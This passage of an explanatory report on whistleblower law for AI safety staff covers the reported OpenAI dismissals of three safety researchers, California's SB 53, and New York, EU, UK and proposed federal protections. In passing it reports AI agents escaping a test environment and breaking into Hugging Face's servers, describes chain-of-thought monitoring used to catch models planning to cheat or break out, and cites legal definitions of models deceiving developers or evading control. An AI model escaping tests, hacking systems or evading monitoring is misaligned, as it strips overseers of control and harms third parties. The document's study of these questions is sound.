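Now suppose her manager also tells her to inform a federal agency that the model passed. She refuses, because the statement would be false, and the company dismisses her. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency, so her case is the first kind on Gantt's list. California accepts federal law as a source of public policy. She also has less to prove about the model. In an older case cited in Green's, an aircraft supplier broke this law by sending cockpits with false approval certificates,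 though nobody proved the cockpits were defective.

She could still lose, because the judge would have to agree that the law expresses a fundamental policy, and she would have to prove that her refusal was a substantial reason for the dismissal. The company might say that it was reorganising her team, much as Mariani's and Green's employers did, but a jury could decide whether to believe it. If she won, she could recover lost pay, damages for emotional distress and perhaps punitive damages.

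In this second case, the codes and a society's brief could help to show that she acted as a careful professional would, and to answer a claim that she was merely being difficult. She would need to choose her statute carefully. The brewing company's employee had referred vaguely to federal alcohol, tobacco and firearms laws, and the judges wanted a specific provision. Exemptions could also defeat her claim. California's judges have refused to apply a ban on age discrimination to small employers that the legislature had exempted. If a safety law covered only the largest AI developers, a researcher at a smaller lab probably could not use it to challenge her dismissal, even if her model had failed the same test. Whistleblower statutes for AI staff offer a separate claim with its own conditions.

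## The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

In the most prominent real case, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around 1 October 2026. The two sides dispute whether it did so because they reported a danger, which a hypothetical case could simply assume. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. They say it punished them for caring more about safety than about the company's short-term interests. Neither side has published evidence that would show who is right.

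### Their work and their outside contacts

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, to investigate independently, and METR published its report in late August. Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Korbak was also METR's technical point of contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the fullest news account of the dismissals. His job therefore included talking to outsiders about a security failure.

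Balesni also worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Safety staff can read this text, or have another model read it, to catch a plan to cheat or break out of a test. They lose that check if developers build models whose reasoning people can't follow. The issue was sensitive at OpenAI, which had recently released GPT-6 Astra, a model it described as harder to monitor.

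Wang was a program manager on the safety team. Forlini doesn't list her among those who worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

The dismissals came at an awkward time for OpenAI. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently endorsed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". At the end of September, its president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary accord at the White House committing companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI dismissed METR's contact two days later. The article, whose three writers campaign for AI whistleblowers, treats the sequence as evidence of bad faith. The sequence does look inconsistent, but a company can sincerely want outside evaluators and still object to what an employee tells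 them.

### The reasons each side gives

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI confirmed them the same day, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). In the statement that Forlini quotes, the company accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", but it did not identify the information or the procedures.

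On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized", and that the company's communications about them had left colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to keep its models open to monitoring and to honour its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or to limit what evaluators could see.

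In the letter, the three denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to The Information, a technology news site that published an article on the subject on 1 September. They also denied doing anything improper in their contacts with METR. In a passage that Koch quotes, they wrote that they did not believe they had gone beyond "the mandates of our jobs" in dealing with outsiders. They stated this only as their belief, so there may be disagreement about where those mandates ended.

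OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations.

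Each of the three describes a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. The reason, which he received only verbally, was the way he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out.
- Wang says that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting work. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department never finished the job. In Koch's retelling, she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.
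- Balesni says he heard that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The letter adds that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI has responded with statements about the three as a group, so nobody outside the company could tell if it was right about one of them and wrong about another. Wang's case seems to have little in common with the other two. It concerns opening an executive's email, which is a question of access to information inside OpenAI, whereas Korbak and Balesni describe complaints about what they told people outside the company.

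Korbak's version also conflicts with what OpenAI told Forlini, since the company did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. Both could be true if OpenAI objected to how he talked to METR, perhaps because he sent something through the wrong channel, and doesn't regard that as dismissing him for talking to METR. Without a written reason, there is only his account and the company's. METR has its own record of those conversations but doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the dismissals.

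### The Signal chats

A more specific accusation appeared later in October. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The expert was Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

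If they did send Greenblatt model designs, OpenAI had a serious complaint. Unreleased designs are among a company's most valuable secrets, and OpenAI had brought in METR, not Greenblatt, to investigate. OpenAI also had recent cause to worry about security. According to Free Press Journal, the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, though. Many people who work on computer security use them by habit, and someone who discusses an employer with a friend may want privacy even with no secret to pass on. Once the messages are deleted, neither OpenAI nor the researcher can use them to prove whether the researcher leaked a design. Greenblatt could describe what the researcher told him, but OpenAI might not believe him.

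Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and that it cited sensitive information. They also seem to agree that at least some contact with outside safety organisations was legitimate work. They disagree about whether anyone broke a rule and whether the alleged violations were the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not published its investigation or specified which policy it believes each person broke. It has not explained publicly how it came to examine personal phones, or whether the owners agreed freely.

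### Questions from Congress

On 29 October twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the "apparent whistleblowers". They sent 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information.

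An engineering society would have to ask much the same questions before it could support the three. Casar's letter opens with the dismissals, while the California engineers' petition about BART did not mention the dismissals in that case. But a letter from members of the minority party is only a request. Casar's group could not demand OpenAI's documents, as a committee with subpoena power could.

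The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. By the time of the second letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The lawmakers wanted the pause to last until independent oversight was in place.

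The two employees may not have been among the three whom OpenAI later dismissed. Still, the exchange shows executives putting a release schedule ahead of a safety concern, which makes the researchers' account of their employer more believable in general. It doesn't show what any of the researchers sent to METR or Greenblatt.

As of 31 October, the three had apparently not sued. A lawsuit could eventually force OpenAI to produce some of its evidence, unless the company settled first or had the case sent to private arbitration.

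### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

Wang wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". In the spring of 2024, the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, and Silicon UK reported that it wasn't clear what the two had leaked, if anything. Aschenbrenner later said that he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security and had refused to sign a staff letter calling on the board to resign.

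A dispute followed in May 2024 over OpenAI's exit papers, which included a promise not to criticise the company. Departing employees who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Once the terms became public, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. It released former staff from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them. Until then, an engineer who left over a safety concern might have had to choose between describing it publicly and keeping much of her pay.

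In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024) and complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for calling the company reckless without offering many details. The criticism was fair, but the lack of detail also illustrated their complaint, because the agreements covered those details.

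The letter, which VentureBeat reprinted in full, asked companies to accept four principles. Companies should not enforce promises that stop people from criticising them over risks. They should set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They should support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

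These principles are more useful to AI staff than the engineering codes in one respect, because they recognise independent experts as appropriate people to tell about safety concerns. METR would clearly qualify, and Redwood Research might. But the principles would not excuse everything OpenAI reportedly suspects. Someone who privately sent a model's design to an outside expert without first trying the company's own channels would have gone beyond what the signatories asked for.

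In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called this "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO, citing The Wall Street Journal.

In all three rounds of dismissals, the company cited misconduct and critics suspected another motive. That pattern is a reason to ask for evidence, but it proves little. OpenAI employs thousands of people, and some of those who criticise it will also break its rules. Reporters are more likely to cover a safety researcher's dismissal than an accountant's. The non-disparagement terms are stronger evidence about OpenAI's attitude to criticism, because they were in its own documents and it dropped them when they became public.

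### Silence in meetings

The three researchers feared that their dismissals would discourage others. A Movchan Agency survey published the same month suggests that many AI workers already keep quiet. In it, 82 per cent of respondents said they had stayed silent about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 54 per cent said this had happened more than once.

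The 82 per cent figure covers three kinds of concern, only one of which is safety. An employee who doubted a sales claim about a chatbot's accuracy would count, as would one who feared that a model might help someone build a weapon. The figure includes anyone who kept quiet even once, so it doesn't show that 82 per cent of workers usually do. Without a comparable survey from before October, it also can't show whether the OpenAI dismissals made workers more likely to keep quiet. How well the survey describes staff at a company like OpenAI depends on whom Movchan counted as AI workers and how it found them.

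Asked why they had stayed silent, 42 per cent said they feared the industry would blacklist them, and 40 per cent said they feared losing equity. A professional society might help a little with blacklisting. If it investigated a dismissal and found that the engineer had behaved properly, she could show the finding to her next employer. It could do almost nothing about lost equity, because a researcher's unvested shares in a leading AI company may be worth far more than any society could pay her. BART's engineers had no shares to lose, and they still settled because they were short of money.

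In the same survey, 72 per cent of respondents said they would personally support a memorandum to pause work on AI capabilities. Together with the 82 per cent, this suggests that many of them are more worried than they tell their managers. But people worried about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it.

### The codes on the researchers' account

If what the three have said is true, Korbak and Balesni talked to outsiders only as their jobs required, and Wang opened one email by mistake.

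OpenAI would then have little basis for complaint under any of the three codes. NSPE's stricter confidentiality clause forbids engineers to disclose an employer's technical processes without consent, but OpenAI consented to METR's inquiry by commissioning it. METR also clearly counts as one of the "appropriate parties" in ACM's clause on machine learning, since OpenAI appointed it as the investigator.

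It is less clear that the three were dismissed for following a code. Disclosure clauses apply when there is a danger to report. The letter raises a general concern that OpenAI might lose the ability to monitor its models, but the public accounts don't describe a particular danger that Korbak or Balesni reported and managers ignored. If Korbak only answered METR's technical questions, he was doing his job well, and a society would have to read its code too broadly to count that as a safety disclosure.

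Balesni has the best argument. ACM's clause on machine learning calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing risks, and someone who tries to keep a model's reasoning readable is plainly doing that. IEEE's duty to disclose factors that "might" endanger the public is broad enough to cover a warning that a company is losing the ability to follow its models' reasoning. Under IEEE's support bylaw, losing his job partly for acting on those principles would be enough, even if he is not a member. NSPE's rule fits less well because neither he nor Korbak has publicly described a manager overruling his judgment about a danger.

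The codes would help Wang least. ACM's code tells professionals not to access other people's data unless they reasonably believe they have permission. She had asked IT to remove her access, so she knew she no longer needed it, but a genuine accident that she reported at once is hardly an ethical failing, and a society could say so. To call her dismissal retaliation, it would need evidence that OpenAI used the email as a pretext.

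The two employees who warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in fit the codes better than any of the three. They saw a specific weakness, reported it to the people who could fix it and were told that the schedule came first. At that point, ACM's code would have supported them if they had considered going outside the company.

### The codes on OpenAI's account

Suppose OpenAI is right that the researchers sent Greenblatt details of its model designs. A model's design is a technical process under NSPE's stricter clause. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review has excused engineers from confidentiality when they needed to report a danger, but it had in mind reports to public authorities. Greenblatt worked for a private organisation with no power to make OpenAI act.

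ACM's exception to confidentiality would probably not cover the disclosure either, for the same reason. The three could argue that only an outside expert could tell them whether a design was dangerous. That argument is reasonable because governments have few such experts, but they would have to explain why they couldn't have asked METR or described the danger without revealing the design. Even IEEE's code, which doesn't mention employers' secrets, might count against them, because leaking a trade secret can be unlawful.

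In a milder version of OpenAI's account, the three broke a policy without revealing any secret, perhaps by discussing work on their own phones when the rules required company systems. A preference for Signal doesn't sound like the "compelling ethical justification" that ACM's code requires for breaking an employer's rule. But most people would think dismissal a harsh punishment for it, and the codes don't cover how severely an employer may punish a minor offence.

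Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule that many colleagues also broke, and OpenAI may have enforced it against them because they had become inconvenient. IEEE's lawyers in the BART case allowed for such mixed motives with their "substantial part" test. Applying that test to OpenAI would require knowing how it had treated other employees who used disappearing messages or kept old access to an executive's email.

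### The evidence a society would need

IEEE could judge Virginia Edgerton's dismissal without her employer's records because everybody agreed on what she had done. It could not take that route with the OpenAI researchers, because the two sides disagree about what the researchers did. A society would have to establish the facts first, and most of them are in confidential records:

| Question | Evidence that would help | Who probably has it |
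|---|---|---|
| Did Korbak tell METR more than he was allowed to? | The terms of METR's inquiry and their messages | OpenAI and METR |
| Did Wang open the email by accident? | Access logs, her request to IT and her report of the mistake | OpenAI |
| Did Balesni remove everything sensitive? | The documents before and after he edited them | OpenAI and the recipients |
| What did the three tell Greenblatt? | Any surviving messages, and the participants' testimony | The three, Greenblatt and perhaps OpenAI |
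| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | Its investigation file, executives' messages and records of similar cases | OpenAI |

OpenAI has most of this evidence, and no engineering society could make it cooperate. It would also have legitimate reasons to refuse, since the file might contain model designs, other employees' private information and details of unfixed security weaknesses. METR may have signed its own confidentiality agreement.

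To prove that they had not disclosed confidential information, the researchers might have to show a society's volunteers some of the documents in question, which OpenAI could treat as a new disclosure. They could safely hand over their own accounts and perhaps their dismissal papers, but a society that relied on these alone would hear only one side.

Even a society that obtained the documents would need help interpreting them. Whether a message about a model's design revealed a secret depends on what competitors already knew, and competitors employ most of the people best able to judge that. A panel would need experts whom both sides trusted and who had agreed to keep OpenAI's secrets.

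With much less evidence, a society could make a narrower finding about whether OpenAI told each person in writing which rule they had broken and gave them a chance to answer before dismissing them. Korbak says he received his reason only verbally, in a meeting that ended with a guard escorting him out. If he has no written explanation, he can say so under oath, and OpenAI could easily refute him by producing one. The finding would have no legal force, since an at-will employer generally doesn't owe anyone a reason. But it would let a society criticise how OpenAI carried out the dismissals without guessing what was in the Signal chats.

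## Whistleblower laws for AI staff, and who may receive a report

A whistleblower law forbids employers to retaliate against employees for making certain reports. Coverage usually depends on what the employee discloses, how good her reasons are for believing it, and whom she tells. Lawyers call a report that meets all the conditions a protected disclosure. The engineering codes leave the choice of recipient open or refer vaguely to "appropriate" parties, but most whistleblower laws list the recipients. An employee who tells anyone else can lose her protection even if her report is true.

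### California's SB 53

California's law for AI staff is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The legislature passed it in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

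The strongest protection is for a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a harmful theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, but a court could read the definition more narrowly. Contractors don't qualify, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

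A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53 itself, or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count towards the billion. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

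- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that this excludes a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so she is still protected if she turns out to be wrong.

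Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not protect a report to a professional society such as IEEE or ACM, to a journalist, or to an outside evaluator such as METR, whose contacts with staff were at issue in the OpenAI dismissals.

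Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company has to update the reporter every month on its investigation and tell its officers and directors about the reports every quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses. But SB 53 doesn't forbid a company from working out who sent a report, which may be easy on a small safety team.

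If the company dismisses her, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. This is much easier for her than an ordinary public-policy claim, where she would have to prove that her conduct was a substantial reason for the dismissal. A judge can also issue a temporary order against the retaliation before the case ends, and must consider whether the company's behaviour would frighten other staff. An order that kept her in her job would reduce the kind of financial pressure that made the BART engineers settle. If she wins, the judge may make the company pay her lawyers.

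Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects anyone who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to deal with it. It also covers testimony to a public body holding an inquiry. A professional society's inquiry wouldn't count, because the society is a private organisation.

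The general law has become more useful to AI staff because SB 53 gives them more violations to report. A large developer that releases a model in breach of its own published framework now breaks state law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Any employee of the developer may report the breach, whatever their job. A dismissed engineer may also be able to cite SB 53 as the statute that California courts require for a public-policy claim.

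### The dispute over SB 53

Early drafts of the bill would have protected contractors, board members and every employee. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill's authors narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns, in part by removing contractors from the whistleblower provisions. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, found that much of the rewriting happened between 2 and 5 September, about a week before the legislature finished work. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details.

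The narrower definition disappointed two groups that had supported early drafts. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, thought it threatened accountability in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk was large enough.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, and that the sponsors took the labs' worries about trade secrets seriously. Wiener also defended the compromise, arguing that SB 53 protects reports of dangerous practices that break no law, which California's general law does not.

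SB 53 protects reports to managers and to the government, but not leaks to the press, and it exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. A contractor who told the attorney general about a dangerous model would therefore pose little threat to trade secrets, which weakens Gandhi's argument. The better argument for a narrow definition is that safety staff understand the risks best and would send the attorney general fewer mistaken reports, but that is also true of contractors whose job is to test models.

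Some criticism of SB 53 goes too far. The statute covers reports of a foreseeable catastrophic risk, so it can protect employees before harm occurs, although the San Francisco Public Press lists it as giving no such protection. Employees need only reasonable cause, so Rosenberg's crystal ball comparison overstates what they have to know. Her objection to the threshold is sound, because a researcher who expects a model to contribute to 20 deaths has no protection under this part of the law, and few safety tests produce an estimate of casualties.

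LawAI also criticises the penalty for retaliation, which the Labor Code caps at $10,000 per violation. That is trivial for a company with revenue of more than $500 million, so the real deterrent is a lawsuit by the employee. LawAI also complains that the attorney general has no duty of confidentiality, but according to the Assembly committee's analysis, covered employees may use the state's whistleblower hotline, and officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their first review of the call.

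It is too early to tell how often staff use the law. The attorney general's first annual report on covered employees' disclosures is not due until 2027.

### New York's law and its attorney general's appeal

New York relies on an existing statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, which covers employees in every industry, former employees and individual contractors. They may report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The statute sets no minimum number of deaths, so a danger to one person can be enough. It protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, such as a court, legislature, regulator or law enforcement agency, but not reports to a professional society.

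In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices to her office. FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes an online portal that accepts anonymous complaints. James did not name any company. Her office will also enforce the RAISE Act, New York's law on large AI developers, from 1 January 2027.

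Section 740 normally requires an employee who responds to this appeal to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body. The law makes exceptions, including for an imminent and serious danger to the public, but an employee who sends an anonymous complaint without first telling a supervisor could lose her protection if the company identifies her.

Reporting to James can also leave people who work in California unprotected. She invited anyone with inside knowledge to come forward, but outside the company, SB 53 protects reports only to California's attorney general and federal authorities. A San Francisco researcher who tells James about a violation of law probably has protection under California's general whistleblower statute. If she reports a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, she probably has none, although the same report to California's attorney general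 would be protected.

### The European directive

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 those laws have included the AI Act. The directive covers contractors, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees, and extends to relatives who might suffer at work because of the report. An employer that punishes someone who has made a report must prove that it had another reason.

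The report must concern a breach that has happened or is very likely to happen. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a failed safety test could be a breach, although the failure alone is not.

She may report inside the company or go directly to an authority. She may make the information public only under certain conditions. She may do so if she has already told an authority and it did not take appropriate action in time, normally within three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. She may also do so if she reasonably expects that an authority would not deal with the breach properly, or that reporting to one would expose her to retaliation.

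The directive's introductory text lists professional organisations alongside the media, trade unions and campaign groups as places where people make information public. The EU therefore protects a report to an engineering society only when it would protect the same report to a newspaper. Even this limited protection goes further than the American laws. It would help staff in an AI company's Paris or Dublin office, but someone dismissed in San Francisco could hardly rely on it.

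### Bills in Congress

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) think it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned a government body that this might happen.

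Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. Under the text from his office, staff could report violations of federal law and any failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would also protect contractors, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. BillTrack50 lists regulators, law enforcement, Congress and supervisors as the permitted recipients, so a report to a professional society would not qualify.

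A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. According to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, she could get her job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, so an engineering society could file an amicus brief if a case went to court.

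None of the proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Grassley introduced his bill on 15 May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee the same day. More than a year later, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed that referral as the latest action.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). To become law, the amendment would have to get into the Senate's version and survive negotiations with the House.

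The third proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. According to Sayidali and colleagues, its section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers covers reports made inside and outside the company. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's main subjects as transparency, audits and incident reporting. Because the Great American AI Act is only a draft, it does not currently protect employees who report to an engineering society or to anyone else.

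The Great American AI Act could even leave some staff worse off. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If the final text also overrode California's whistleblower provisions, staff there would depend on the protections Congress enacted instead, if any.

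### The UK's prescribed persons

British law already has a way to let staff report to a body outside both the company and the government. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker may disclose information if she reasonably believes that disclosing it is in the public interest and that it tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. A danger to anyone's health or safety is enough, even if nobody has broken a law.

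The conditions get stricter as the recipient is further removed from the employer. A worker who tells her employer needs only that reasonable belief. If she tells a "prescribed person", one of the bodies on an official list, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the subject is within that body's remit, but she doesn't have to tell her employer first. To tell anybody else, such as a journalist, she must usually meet further conditions, such as having already raised the matter with her employer or reasonably fearing retaliation if she does. Telling that recipient must also be reasonable in the circumstances, and she must not be doing it for personal gain.

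Most prescribed persons are regulators, such as the Health and Safety Executive. Some, including the General Medical Council for doctors and the Nursing and Midwifery Council, regulate professions and can stop their registrants from practising, which IEEE and ACM cannot do. But the list also includes the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, a charity that receives reports about child welfare. Although it has the legal power to ask a court to take a child into care, it is the closest precedent for an engineering society because it shows that a prescribed person need not be part of the state.

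Ministers add bodies to the list by order and specify the subjects on which each may receive reports. California could similarly add a fifth recipient to SB 53, a professional body that the attorney general has approved to receive reports about AI risks. A covered employee could then send that body the results of a failed safety test with the same protection she would have in telling her manager.

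The case for this is that the attorney general's office is staffed mainly by lawyers, and LawAI warns that the office will need specialist help to evaluate AI risks. A society could recruit that help from its members. But the state could also hire its own experts or approve an organisation such as METR that already tests models. AI companies would object that many of a society's volunteers work for their competitors, and the objection would be reasonable unless the society used independent staff to handle the reports.

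Prescribed status protects the person who reports, but gives the recipient no new powers, such as the power to demand the company's records. An employment tribunal still decides whether the employer retaliated. British prescribed persons must publish yearly figures on the disclosures they receive, which neither IEEE nor ACM does for safety reports about employers. IEEE would also have to start accepting such reports through its reporting line, which it now refuses to do.

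### Who may receive a report

The table shows whom a worker may tell under each law if her report meets its other conditions.

| Law | Manager | Public authority | Professional society | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | California's attorney general or a federal authority | No | No |
| California, general law | Yes | Any government or law enforcement agency | No | No |
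| New York, section 740 | Yes | Yes, normally after telling the employer | No | No |
| EU directive | Yes | Yes | Only on the conditions for going public | Only on the conditions for going public |
| UK, 1996 Act | Yes | Yes, if prescribed for the subject | If prescribed, or on the stricter conditions | Only on the stricter conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress | No | No |

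### One report, four recipients

Suppose a researcher tests models for a large developer in California. She finds that a new model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The company's published framework rules out releasing such a model, but the company releases it anyway. She writes a short report with her test results and the relevant passage of the framework.

If she gives the report to her manager, both California laws protect her, because it describes a catastrophic risk and a violation of SB 53, and her manager has authority over her. If the company fires her a week later, the timing will help her show that the report contributed to the firing. Her protection doesn't depend on whether the manager acts on the report.

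The attorney general is an equally safe choice, and no confidentiality agreement can prevent the employee from reporting to that office. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also shields her from trade secret claims if she discloses a secret to a government official in confidence and solely to report a suspected violation of law. She should include the passage from the framework because the attorney general can sue over a violation of the framework but has no clear power to act on a danger alone.

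If she sends the same pages to IEEE, neither California law protects her. The company could dismiss her for disclosing confidential test results, and perhaps sue her, even though IEEE's code requires her to disclose dangers promptly. She would be safer giving the report to a lawyer, because the trade secrets statute also protects confidential disclosures to an attorney for the same purpose. The lawyer could then send it to the attorney general. An engineering society could help by paying the lawyer without seeing the report.

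Reporting to a journalist is no safer than reporting to IEEE. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even of an imminent danger. Publication might put more pressure on the company than anything the attorney general does, but the researcher would risk losing her job and possibly being sued.

Sending the report to several people can weaken a good claim. If an employee writes to the attorney general on Monday and sends IEEE a copy on Tuesday, the company can say that it dismissed her for Tuesday's disclosure. It would need clear and convincing evidence of this, but a written confidentiality rule and a record of dismissing others who broke it might be enough. She could still ask IEEE for support without attaching her results.

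Her protection also depends on what happened and where she works. If the model endangered a dozen people and the company had broken no law, neither California statute would protect her, even if she told only her manager. In New York she could, with protection, tell her manager and then the attorney general. In London she could tell her manager or a prescribed person whose remit covered the danger. A report to an engineering society that was not on the list of prescribed persons would have to meet the same conditions as a report to a newspaper.

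## Bodies that back dissenting professionals with more than a code

A researcher whose report meets every condition of a whistleblower law still has to enforce that law herself, often after losing her salary. IEEE, ACM and NSPE would give her little help. People in some other occupations can turn to bodies with more power. University teachers have an association that publicly censures employers, and Boeing's engineers have a union. Engineers in Ontario answer to a regulator with legal powers, and structural engineers in Britain can report dangers through a confidential scheme.

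### The AAUP's censure list

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) is a voluntary body, like IEEE, and cannot make a university reinstate anyone. Its influence comes from a standard that employers have also accepted, the 1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure. The statement covers, among other things, when a university may dismiss a professor with tenure, a permanent post. The American Association of Colleges and Universities, which represents institutions, also approved it, and more than 280 other professional and educational organisations have endorsed it.

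When a professor complains that a dismissal broke these principles, the AAUP can investigate and publish a report. Its Council can then vote to put the university's administration on the Censure List, which had 59 names in July 2026. The censure applies to the university's managers and governing board, not to its teaching staff.

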